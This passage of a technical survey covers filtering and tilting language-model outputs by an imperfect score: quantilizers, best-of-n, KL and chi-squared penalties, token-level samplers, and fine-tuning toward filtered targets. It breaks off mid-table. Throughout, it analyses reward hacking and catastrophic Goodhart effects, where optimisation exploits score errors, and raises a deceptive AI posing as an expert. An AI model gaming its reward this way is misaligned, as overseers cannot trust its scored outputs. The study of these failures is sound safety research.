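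Much of the debate about quantilizers on AI safety forums concerns where a safe base would come from. An obvious candidate is a model trained to imitate people, but critics object that it could also imitate a malicious person, or a deceptive AI posing as a helpful expert. Such outputs may be rare, but a strict filter selects from rare outputs. Finding a one-in-a-million idea requires a filter so strict that the guarantee permits a millionfold increase in harm. Defenders reply that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score, for tasks where the base is already safe and mild filtering is enough. That seems right, but it excludes the tasks for which people would most want a stronger system.

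Another criticism is that the hard filter resembles a perfect optimiser that must describe its choice in log₂(1/α) bits. Keeping the top 10 per cent corresponds to 3.3 bits, and keeping one output in a million corresponds to 20. On this view, a strict quantilizer is a powerful optimiser restricted to short messages, and a short message can still be unsafe. The guarantee still limits the average harm, but it is weak when α is tiny.

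Repeated filtering further weakens the limit on how much more likely a harm can become. If a harm requires a particular series of ten actions, and each action is filtered separately to keep 10 per cent of samples, the series can become up to 10^10 times as likely. Filtering whole series at the same rate keeps the limit at ten times, but selects much less strongly on each action.

### Errors with heavy tails

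A fixed α limits the harm but does not ensure any benefit, and a stricter filter can reduce the benefit to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens when X is independent of V and subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the base average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

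In the proof, an output can pass a very high threshold t because its quality V is enormous, its error X is enormous, or both are fairly large. When the error is heavy-tailed, the most common combination by far is an enormous error with ordinary quality. A heavy tail is almost flat far out, so the chance that X exceeds t − V is nearly the same for all ordinary values of V. Passing the threshold therefore gives almost no information about quality.

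The table shows the effect when quality is standard normal and the error is Pareto with index 3. The last column gives the result for a standard normal error at the same acceptance rate.

| Threshold, Pareto error | Acceptance rate | Average quality, Pareto error | Average quality, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.37 |
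| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 3.50 |

The heavy-tailed error does no damage at lenient thresholds, so testing only those would not reveal the problem. The best threshold is around 3, and filtering more strictly than that makes the outputs worse.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent the same failure. A model can raise the average of any heavy-tailed score with almost no increase in KL divergence by making enormous scores slightly more common, and here nearly all of the gain is error. If the score is the sum of normally distributed quality and a Pareto-distributed error, making 0.12 per cent of outputs score above 1,000 raises the average score by 1.73 points but average quality by only about four millionths of a point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a language model's score has a heavy-tailed error and quality is light-tailed, the average score can grow without limit in this way while quality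 ends up no higher than the base model's.

This proves that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still let quality rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on divergence, because once the average score is large, a model can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and stay within the limit by giving up some quality elsewhere. They offer this as a plausible argument rather than a theorem.

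Capping the score prevents the failure but can introduce another. For example, a trading system's actual profits are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward penalizes a large loss and a ruinous one equally.

### Independent errors with light tails

Both filters can raise quality without limit if quality has no upper limit, the error is independent of quality, and the error's tail is light enough. For the hard filter, Kwa and colleagues require that the chance of the error exceeding t + 1, divided by its chance of exceeding t, goes to zero as t rises. A normal error meets this condition. Additional error then becomes so rare at high scores that outputs increasingly need high quality to pass.

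The result for the soft filter follows from exp(λs) = exp(λV) · exp(λX). If V and X are independent, multiplying by exp(λX) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the filtered outputs have the same quality as if the classifier had measured V perfectly and λ were unchanged. However, the error increases the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the original model. In the normal example, half of the 1.54 nats comes from raising V and the other half from raising X.

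This argument works only if the tilt exists at every λ, which excludes an error with an exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues state their theorem for all light-tailed errors, which by their definition include exponential ones. But if the error X is exponential with rate 1 and V is standard normal, the tilt exists only for λ below 1. The average of V is λ, so it stays below 1, while the average error grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

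If the error is independent of quality, a hard filter also can't push average quality below the base model's, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves. For any fixed error x, passing the filter means that V is at least t − x, and this condition can't lower the average of V. The same is therefore true when averaging over all errors.

### When the error depends on quality

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. For example, flattery may raise a reply's score while making the reply worse, and strong optimisation will favour such features. When errors depend on quality, filtering can do harm even if the score is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose 99 per cent of outputs have a quality between −1 and 1, and the classifier scores them perfectly. The other 1 per cent have a quality of −10, and the classifier's error on them is +20 or −20 with equal probability,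 so they score 10 or −30. A hard filter at t = 5 then accepts only outputs with a quality of −10.

Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case. Quality is standard normal. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. If every output had an independent error of that size, stricter thresholds would raise quality without limit. Removing the errors from the best and worst outputs spoils this, because an excellent output can no longer get a lucky boost, and lucky ordinary outputs take its place. (The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0. It is actually 1, since the ordinary outputs with V close to 1 need the least luck.)

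Their tests of reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Using their optimiser's best text 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats. They note that a hard filter with the same divergence, which would keep only the top one in about 630,000 replies, would raise the reward far more. But these tests measured the whole score, of which the error is only a part. A light-tailed score is good evidence that the error is also light-tailed, because a heavy tail in the error would be hidden only if a heavy tail in true quality cancelled it. It is no evidence that the error is independent of true quality.

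Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true quality eventually fell as they optimised harder against small reward models. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality cannot cause such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, although a better search might still find heavy tails. They conclude that in either case the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

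### Choosing how strongly to filter

If the average of V rises at first and then falls as the filter gets stricter, the best setting is at the peak. For the soft filter, the peak is where the covariance between V and the score is zero under the tilted distribution. For the hard filter, it is where outputs exactly at the threshold have the same average V as all the accepted outputs together.

For example, suppose the scores are standard normal and m(s) = s − s²/4, so that quality peaks at a score of 2. The base's average quality is −0.25. The best tilt has λ = 2 and raises the average to 0.75. The best hard filter has a threshold t of about 1.62, accepts 5 per cent of outputs and raises the average to 0.96. At λ = 4 or t = 4, the average is back to −0.25.

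*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing the filter's strength. It needs a sample of outputs with both the classifier's score and a measure of true quality, which might come from a larger model that takes too much compute to run every time. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles, estimates how average quality changes with the filter's strength, and solves for the strength at which the rate of change is zero. After this one-off calibration, filtering requires only the classifier's score.

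Average quality can have more than one turning point as the strength increases, contrary to the paper's supporting theorem, which allows at most one for any bounded measure of quality. For example, suppose scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities proportional to exp(−3s²). The tilt's average quality rises from 0.05 at λ = 0 to 0.91 at λ = 6, falls to 0.09 at λ = 12, and rises again to 0.95 at λ = 18. The theorem does hold if m itself rises and then falls. Otherwise, it is safer to plot the whole curve than to stop at the first solution.

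The experiments compared best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, with soft best-of-n, which picks one at random with weights exp(λs), where s is the score. One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses. When this affected only the top 5 per cent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on another model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning λ again avoided the decline in true reward. Where a reward model was always at odds with the true reward, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

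*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* allows λ to be negative. The experiment paired a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with an artificial scorer of adjustable accuracy, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. When λ could not be negative, it fell to zero once the scorer's accuracy was 40 per cent or lower, roughly the rate for random guessing. Allowing negative values made accuracy improve again for the worst scorers, because a scorer that is reliably wrong helps to eliminate answers. This works only if the calibration questions resemble the later ones.

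### What the regret bounds compare

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove limits on regret, which is how far the average true quality falls short of the best achievable. They express both score and quality as percentiles between 0 and 1. With unlimited draws, their limits are

Soft best-of-n: √ε(λ) · (√C_s + √C_V) + log(C_V)/λ

Best-of-n: √ε(∞) · (√C_s + √C_V).

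C_s is 1 divided by the base probability of the outputs with the highest score, and C_V is the same for the outputs with the highest quality. The error term, ε(λ) = (1/λ) · log E_P[exp(λX²)], rises from the mean squared error when λ is close to zero to the largest squared error as λ goes to infinity. The error term for best-of-n therefore depends on the classifier's worst mistake, while soft best-of-n has an error term closer to a typical mistake but adds log(C_V)/λ because it doesn't always choose the top output.

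Suppose C_s and C_V are both 100, and the classifier is wrong by 0.04 on 1 per cent of outputs and right on the rest. The upper limit on regret is then 0.80 for best-of-n and 0.13 for soft best-of-n with λ = 100. If the classifier makes no errors, best-of-n has the lower limit. The method with the lower limit may not have the lower regret. The limits are also loose, because if the largest error were 0.05, the best-of-n limit would be 1, which any method satisfies.

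In one experiment, a small language model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and another language model judged the results. With a weak reward model, best-of-n replies became more harmful as the number of draws grew large, and soft best-of-n reduced this effect. The result supports weaker selection but doesn't show that a tilt is better than a threshold, because best-of-n with unlimited draws behaves like a tilt with infinite λ, whereas a hard filter that keeps the top 10 per cent treats every sample it keeps equally.

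### Penalties on large density ratios

Another way to guard against a flawed score is to replace the KL penalty with one that punishes large density ratios more. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the filtered outputs, minus 1. For the hard filter it is 1/α − 1, or 9 at an acceptance rate of 10 per cent. That filter has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a largest density ratio of 10. Here is how far each of these limits would allow some other method to raise a one-in-a-million exploit:

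| Limit | Highest possible share of the exploit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.30 nats | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 0.3% |
| Density ratio of 10 | 0.001% |

A limit on chi-squared divergence also works when errors are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a filter can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation under the base times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a guarantee of this kind from the correlation between score and true reward. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the error's standard deviation is 0.45. Keeping the top 10 per cent of normal scores can then raise the average error by at most 1.34, so at least 0.41 of the 1.755-point gain in score is a gain in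 true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the inequality no longer guarantees any gain in true reward.

Maximising the average score with a chi-squared penalty produces a third filter. It discards every output scoring below a cutoff τ and gives the rest a density ratio proportional to s − τ. The table compares the three filters in the normal example, each set to an average score of 1.755.

| Filter | Chi-squared divergence | Exploit (score 6) | Disaster (score −2) |
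|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, t = 1.28 | 9 | 0.001% | 0 |
| Linear, τ = 0.79 | 6.9 | 0.004% | 0 |
| Soft, λ = 1.755 | 20.8 | 0.8% | 0.006% |

The soft filter has the smallest KL divergence of any distribution with this average score, but its chi-squared divergence is three times the linear filter's. The linear filter still gives more weight to higher-scoring outputs among those it accepts, but it does not increase the exploit's weight exponentially.

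Limiting density ratios also limits how much more common good outputs can become. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a filter with a largest ratio of 10 can raise that to at most once in 100,000, even if the classifier recognises the solution perfectly. These penalties therefore suit a base model that already produces good outputs fairly often.

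## Drawing filtered outputs from a model

Because nobody can compute Z for a real language model, sampling methods must produce filtered outputs using draws from the base model and their scores. The methods differ in how many draws they need and how closely their outputs follow the intended filter.

### Rejection sampling

To sample from the hard filter, one draws outputs from the model until one scores at least t, then returns that output. Each draw returns a passing output x with probability P(x) and succeeds with probability α, so the returned outputs follow P(x)/α exactly. This takes 1/α draws on average. At an acceptance rate of 10 per cent the average is 10 draws, though about one output in a hundred needs more than 44. The hard filter's KL divergence is log(1/α), so the average number of draws is the exponential of that divergence.

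To sample from the tilt, we accept each draw with probability exp(λ(s − s_max)), where s_max is the highest possible score. The overall acceptance rate is Z/exp(λ s_max), so each accepted sample takes exp(λ s_max)/Z draws on average. This number is also the tilt's largest density ratio. For the five replies A to E at λ = 1, it is 4.67.

Exact rejection sampling from P needs, on average, at least as many draws per output as the target's largest density ratio to P. The hard filter has the highest average score of any distribution with the same largest ratio, so it needs the fewest draws to reach that average. With uniform scores, the tilt with λ = 20 takes about 20 draws per output, while the hard filter with the same mean of 0.95 takes 10. For the five replies, the hard filter takes 2.9 draws and the tilt with the same average score takes 6.8.

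The tilt's sampler also requires s_max. Setting it too high by g still gives outputs that follow the tilt, but multiplies the average number of draws per output by exp(λg). In the uniform example, using 1.2 instead of 1 raises that number from 20 to about 1,100. If the scores have no maximum, as with normal scores, no exact sampler of this kind exists.

### Capping the density ratio

The sampler can instead accept a draw with score s with probability min(1, exp(λ(s − b))), where b is the score at and above which every draw is accepted. Draws scoring below b have the same relative weights as under the tilt, while all draws scoring above b have equal weight. Lowering b reduces the number of draws needed but gives equal weight to more of the upper tail.

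The capped rule, usually called optimal budgeted rejection sampling, gets as close to the tilt in total variation distance as any method with the same average number of draws. Suppose a method draws K outputs on average and returns one of them. An output x appears K·P(x) times on average among the draws, so its density ratio can't exceed K. If the tilt gives some outputs more than K times their base probability, the method's total variation distance from the tilt is at least the sum of those excesses. The capped rule reaches this minimum when b makes the acceptance rate 1/K, because no output below the limit loses probability relative to the tilt.

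It gives these results for standard normal scores and λ = 1.755. The last column is for the worthless reply with a score of 6 and a base probability of one in a million.

| Average draws | b | Mean score | Distance from the tilt | Share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.39 | 19% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.49 | 1.71 | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.81 | 1.75 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Exact tilt | – | 1.755 | 0 | 0.8% |

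With only 10 draws, the hard filter reaches a mean score of 1.755 and the capped tilt reaches 1.39. The capped rule is the closest approximation to the tilt, but it does not aim for the highest average score. The cap may be an advantage for anyone who doubts the classifier's top scores.

### Choosing from a finite batch

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws at random with weights exp(λs). It doesn't need a maximum score, because it replaces Z with the average weight in the batch. At λ = 0 it returns a base output, and as λ goes to infinity it returns the best of the n. As n grows with λ fixed, its distribution approaches the tilt. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves this limit for bounded scores.

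Small batches make the filter much weaker. With two draws from the five replies and λ = 1, reply A appears 24 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent, and reply E appears 8.5 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent. Two draws can at most double E's base probability, so it could never exceed 10 per cent.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilt from the method's output distribution is at most log(1 + C/n), where C is the chi-squared divergence of the tilt from the base. For uniform scores and λ = 20, C is 9, so 86 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. If one knows only that the scores lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires about exp(λ)/0.4 draws, or 1.2 billion at the same λ. It requires so many because it must cover cases where nearly every output scores 0 and a tiny share scores 1. The tilt may then put much of its probability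 on outputs that a small batch almost never contains.

For a fixed, finite set of outputs, the divergence falls faster than 1/n, although the paper claims that in general it cannot. With λ = 1 and a yes-or-no score that 35 per cent of outputs pass, the divergence is 0.0015 nats at n = 10 and 0.000014 nats at n = 100, so ten times the draws reduce it about a hundredfold. The upper bound is correct, but it can be many times larger than the actual divergence when the batch is large.

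Before that point, the batch has to grow roughly as exp(D), where D is the tilt's KL divergence from the base. D is the average, over the tilt's outputs, of the log ratio of their density under the tilt to their density under the base. If most of those outputs have log ratios close to D, they are about exp(D) times rarer under the base. A batch much smaller than exp(D) will usually contain none of them, so reweighting can't favour them. In a batch much larger than exp(D), they appear many times and their weights average out.

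How much larger than exp(D) the batch must be depends on how widely the log ratios vary. For normally distributed scores, D is λ²/2 and the log ratio has a standard deviation of λ. At λ = 1.755, exp(D) is only 4.7, but adding one standard deviation to D raises the figure to 27. At λ = 5, the two figures are about 270,000 and 40 million. The hard filter's log ratios don't vary, so exp(D) is exactly 1/α. Even so, at α = 10 per cent, a batch of 10 contains no passing output 35 per cent of the time.

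### Best-of-n as an intermediate filter

Best-of-n always keeps the highest score in the batch. Let F be the share of base outputs that score below x. If scores never tie, x wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be x. The density ratio is therefore

Q(x)/P(x) = nF^(n−1).

It rises smoothly with the percentile and never exceeds n. The average of log F over the winning outputs is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

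D(Q||P) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 10 this is 1.40 nats. The table compares best-of-10 with the hard filter and the tilt on standard normal scores, with both set to the same mean.

| Filter, mean 1.54 | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Variance | Share below 1.02 | Share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, t = 1.02 | 6.5 | 1.87 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0006% |
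| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 19% | 0.001% |
| Tilt, λ = 1.54 | No exact sampler | 1.18 | 1 | 30% | 0.3% |

Best-of-10 lies between the other two in KL divergence, variance and the share of low scores. Its upper tail is much closer to the hard filter's, because both limit the density ratio. It is useful in practice because it always stops after 10 draws, which fixes the amount of computation. However, it can't guarantee that any single output is good, because if all 10 draws are bad, it returns the least bad one.

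Ties make the KL formula an overestimate. For the five replies, the actual divergence is 1.19 nats at n = 10, and it can't exceed 3.00, the divergence of always giving reply E, however large n becomes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that early papers treated the formula as exact, and credits Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh with proofs that it is an upper bound. The paper also gives an example with three outputs where best-of-n gets less reward than the tilt for the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n comes close to the tilt at every n if λ isn't too large for the batch.

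Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, n and λ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reduces them to one with best-of-Poisson:

1. Draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1 to get n.
2. Draw n outputs and return the one with the highest score.

Averaging nF^(n−1) over the random n gives a density ratio of (μF + 1) · exp(μ(F − 1)). The exponential factor is a tilt on the percentile F, and the other factor changes slowly when μ is large, so best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is very close to the tilt's at the same average percentile. For an average percentile of 0.95, best-of-Poisson needs μ = 18.9, or about 20 draws on average, the same as rejection sampling for the matching tilt. The KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is then less than 0.0001 nats above the tilt's.

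Best-of-Poisson approximates a tilt on the percentiles of the classifier's scores, not on the raw scores, so it can make an output at most μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the original model.

All of these methods draw independently from the same base, which limits what they can find. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, cite a result by Huang and colleagues that measures this limit. For a given target distribution, M is the smallest cap on the ratio of target density to base density that leaves only a share ε of the target's probability above the cap. About M·log(1/ε) draws are enough for best-of-n to come within 2ε of the target's average score. In the worst case, no method using independent draws gets within ε with fewer than M draws.

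Yu and colleagues try to get below this limit by adding each answer that passes a hard filter to the prompt before drawing the next one, which changes the base distribution. In their theory, the model is a mixture of sources, some better than others, and good answers in the prompt make it imitate a better source. They report consistent gains over best-of-n for the same budget. The results no longer follow a filtered version of the original base distribution, so the method is better suited to finding one good answer than to drawing a faithful sample.

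### Filtering one token at a time

Scoring only finished texts is impractical when every part of a long text has to be right. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, and a filter that rejects any text containing c. A text of 50 tokens passes with probability (2/3)^50, so rejection sampling has to generate about 640 million texts on average to get one that passes. If each c is instead rejected as it appears and only that token is redrawn, a passing text takes about 75 tokens on average.

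Averages over long texts cause a similar problem. Suppose half of a model's tokens are good, independently of each other, and someone wants a text in which 60 per cent are good. For 1,000 tokens, a standard tail bound implies that best-of-n needs hundreds of millions of texts. Drawing each token twice and keeping the better one makes 75 per cent of them good. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes this comparison for general text lengths, with the caveats that real tokens aren't independent and that scoring every token may take a lot of computation.

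Blocking bad tokens as they appear gives the wrong distribution in real text. Suppose a reply is equally likely to start with X or Y, and that 10 per cent of the replies starting with X pass the filter and 90 per cent of those starting with Y do. After an exact hard filter, 10 per cent of replies start with X. A sampler that chooses the first token normally and blocks violations only later starts half of its replies with X, then has to finish them with one of the few continuations that pass.

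To avoid this, the sampler needs to know the expected future weight of each partial text. Let w(x) be the weight of a finished text, which is 1 or 0 for the hard filter and exp(λs(x)) for the tilt. Let W(y) be the average of w over all the ways the base model might finish a partial text y. The filtered probability of all texts that begin with y is P(y)W(y)/Z. Dividing this by the same expression for the text without its last token gives the rule for choosing the next token:

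filtered probability of token a after y = P(a | y) · W(ya) / W(y).

For the hard filter, W is the chance that the finished text will pass. For the tilt, it is the average of exp(λs), which can differ greatly from exp(λ × the average score). Suppose that texts beginning with X always score 1, and texts beginning with Y score 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average scores are equal, but at λ = 2 the tilt multiplies the odds of Y relative to X by 3.8. A model trained to predict the average score would give X and Y the same value.

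Kim and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always compute the filtered probabilities token by token. They imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a guessed solution, and a filter that checks the guess. The filtered distribution contains only solvable puzzles with valid solutions. If a language model could follow that distribution exactly, its token probabilities would reveal which puzzles have a solution, without anyone having to solve them.

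### What errors in the future weight do

In practice, people train a second model to estimate W from completed samples, and small errors in the estimates can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the texts of a, b and c, and suppose that the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever a is the latest token. At ε = 0.1, the sampler's chance of choosing a rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is 13 per cent for texts of 50 tokens, 55 per cent for 1,000 and 98 per cent for 10,000. Every text still passes the filter, so checking the pass rate would not reveal the error.

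Estimates are worse when they lag behind the text. An estimate that reflects every token except the latest gives all candidates for the next token the same weight, so the sampler reproduces the base model.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure how far each estimate can differ from the average of the estimates one step later. If the two always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, token-by-token sampling over T steps has a total variation error of at most 2Tε. For 1,000 steps, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05 per cent. They also prove that, in the worst case, any sampler using such estimates needs a number of steps that grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). At T = 1,000, that factor is about 10^28 for ε = 0.1 and about 2 for ε = 0.001.

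Several samplers correct these errors with extra computation. VGB, a method by Rohatgi and colleagues, lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, the sampler does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds a token, with a weight equal to the token's base probability times the estimate for the longer text, or deletes the latest token, with a weight equal to the estimate for the current text. An overestimate for a partial text therefore makes the sampler more likely to reach that text, but also more likely to delete its latest token. As long as the weights of finished texts are exact, the distribution of finished texts approaches the correct filtered distribution even though the estimates for partial texts are wrong.

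For a text of H tokens, the computation grows roughly as H³, which is far less than exponential growth but still a lot for long texts. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's lower bound, because VGB's guarantee requires every estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true W. Zhu and Lu's condition compares neighbouring estimates, so small discrepancies can build up over the whole text.

VGB showed modest gains in experiments. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods did not differ clearly in the types of data their tests used or in how many distinct tests they produced.

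Sequential Monte Carlo works on many partial texts at once. After each step, it copies those whose estimated weight has risen and drops those whose weight has fallen. Zhu and Lu prove that the number of texts needs to grow only polynomially with T if ε is no more than about 1/T. The guarantee is loose, though. If no estimate more than doubles or halves in one step, it requires 32,000 texts to get within 10 per cent of the target over 100 steps, even when the estimates are perfect.

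Capped acceptance also works step by step. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to set a separate cap for each partial output. If no continuation can score highly, the cap is low and the sampler accepts the next step quickly. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the method matched best-of-n with a seventh as many draws, and ordinary rejection sampling with about a twelfth as many. With a language model that generates text by diffusion, the saving over best-of-n was 20 to 40 per cent.

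### Guaranteed constraints with a better starting model

Kim and colleagues combine an imperfect model with an exact final check. Their method, GUARD, first trains a model R to approximate the hard-filtered distribution G, then draws whole texts from R until one passes. Every returned text therefore meets the requirement, whatever R's faults. If G′ is the distribution of the returned texts and α_R is the share of R's texts that pass, then

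D(G||R) = D(G||G′) + log(1/α_R).

This is the identity that gives the hard filter's minimum divergence, with R in place of the base model. Both terms on the right are non-negative, so reducing D(G||R) limits both the distortion and the number of texts drawn for each one returned. If R is within 1 nat of G, at least 37 per cent of R's texts pass the filter, and the returned texts are also within 1 nat of G.

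In the first test, 30-token texts from the language model Gemma-2B had to contain the word "amazing". In the second, GPT-2, an older model trained further on short stories, had to give an unhappy opening a happy ending, with a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier.

| Requirement | Base acceptance rate | GUARD's acceptance rate | Average draws, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
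| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

Training for the first task used 800,000 draws. Counting only draws, GUARD makes up for this after about 1,850 outputs, so it suits a requirement that someone will apply many times.

Prompting the model to include "amazing" and rejecting the failures also raised the acceptance rate without training, but the texts moved far from G. The word clustered near the beginning, whereas in G it appeared fairly evenly throughout. On a measure of how many five-word sequences the texts share, G scored 0.032, GUARD 0.040 and prompting 0.156. The prompted stories also turned cheerful too early. A model can pass often by writing the same few kinds of text, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a sampler reproduces the hard filter.

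## Training a model to reproduce filtered outputs

Sampling methods need extra draws for every filtered output. A developer can instead train the model until its ordinary outputs follow the filtered distribution. The target is the hard filter's distribution when training on accepted outputs, and the tilt when using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Perfect training would match the target exactly, but real training does not, and the method affects which outputs the model loses.

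### Two targets and how to train towards them

To train towards the hard filter, one draws outputs from the base model, keeps those that score at least t, and adjusts a new model M to make the kept outputs as probable as possible. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning. With enough samples, it maximises the average of log M(x) over the hard-filtered distribution P_t. The KL divergence

D(P_t||M) = E_{P_t}[log P_t(x)] − E_{P_t}[log M(x)]

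contains the same average with a minus sign, and its first term does not depend on M. The method therefore minimises D(P_t||M). If every prompt gets the same number of draws, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 90 per cent supplies 90 times as many training examples as one with a rate of 1 per cent. The target for each prompt is still P_t, but easy prompts dominate the training.

Reinforcement learning draws outputs from M itself, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With a KL penalty of weight β, this minimises D(M||P_λ), the divergence of M from the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. M is now the first argument of the divergence instead of the second.

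Training towards a given target can minimise the divergence in either order. Jiao and colleagues propose training towards the tilt without reinforcement learning. Their method weights each base output by exp(λs)/Z and maximises the weighted average of log M(x), which minimises D(P_λ||M). The drawback is that a few outputs get most of the weight when λ is large.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of outputs to train M toward the tilt. Bai and colleagues explain that the difference between two outputs' log density ratios under the tilt is λ times the difference between their scores, because Z cancels. DPO trains M so that the difference between its own log density ratios for the two outputs predicts which one people preferred.

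### Why the direction of KL matters for a hard target

D(M||P_t) is infinite if M gives any probability to an output that the filter rejects. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so this divergence is infinite for nearly all of them. It is infinite whether a model produces a rejected output once in a billion attempts or every time.

D(P_t||M) averages only over accepted outputs, so it is finite if M can produce all of them and infinite otherwise. By the identity behind GUARD, it equals log(1/pass rate) plus the divergence of P_t from M's passing outputs. If half of M's outputs fail the filter, the first term is only 0.69 nats.

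Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs between these two directions. For a setting a between 0 and 1, the divergence is

D_a(M, P_t) = (1 − Σ M(x)^a · P_t(x)^(1−a)) / (a(1 − a)).

The paper writes the setting a as α, which denotes the acceptance rate in this report. As a goes to 0, the divergence becomes D(P_t||M), and as a goes to 1, it becomes D(M||P_t). The paper's example has three outputs, the filter rejects the second, and the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

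| Model's probabilities | Pass rate | a → 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

When a is near 0, the first model is closest to the target because it gives the two accepted outputs equal probability, even though it fails a third of the time. When a is near 1, closeness depends almost entirely on the pass rate, so the third model does nearly as well as the second even though it almost never produces one of the accepted outputs.

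Reinforcement learning avoids the infinity because its target is a tilt, which leaves rejected outputs a little probability. For a verifier that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, the total variation distance between the tilt and the hard filter is

e^(−1/β)(1 − α) / (α + e^(−1/β)(1 − α)).

At β = 0.1, this is 0.4 per cent for a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts, so the two targets are almost the same. It is 98 per cent for a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts.

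Even with a good target, a small β does little to preserve diversity. Suppose a problem has 100 equally likely correct answers and the model learns to give only one of them. Its KL divergence from the base rises by log 100 = 4.6 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.46 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.005 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, dropping the other 99 answers raises the objective overall if it improves accuracy by half a percentage point.

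### An experiment with mathematical proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use a hard filter that keeps only correct answers as their training target. They argue that this target is sound and that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of the divergence it minimises.

The training method samples answers from the current model. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1. A correct one gets (P_t(x)/M(x))^(1−a) − 1, capped at 10 because training is otherwise unstable at low values of a. When a is low, a correct answer gets a large reward if its probability under the current model is well below P_t(x). When a is close to 1, the exponent is almost zero and all correct answers get nearly the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also requires each problem's acceptance rate, which it estimates from only four answers, and using 128 gave no clear advantage.

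They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They used about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 of them for testing. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas and theorems used in the proofs, which is higher when the proofs are more varied. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method.

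| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts | Variety |
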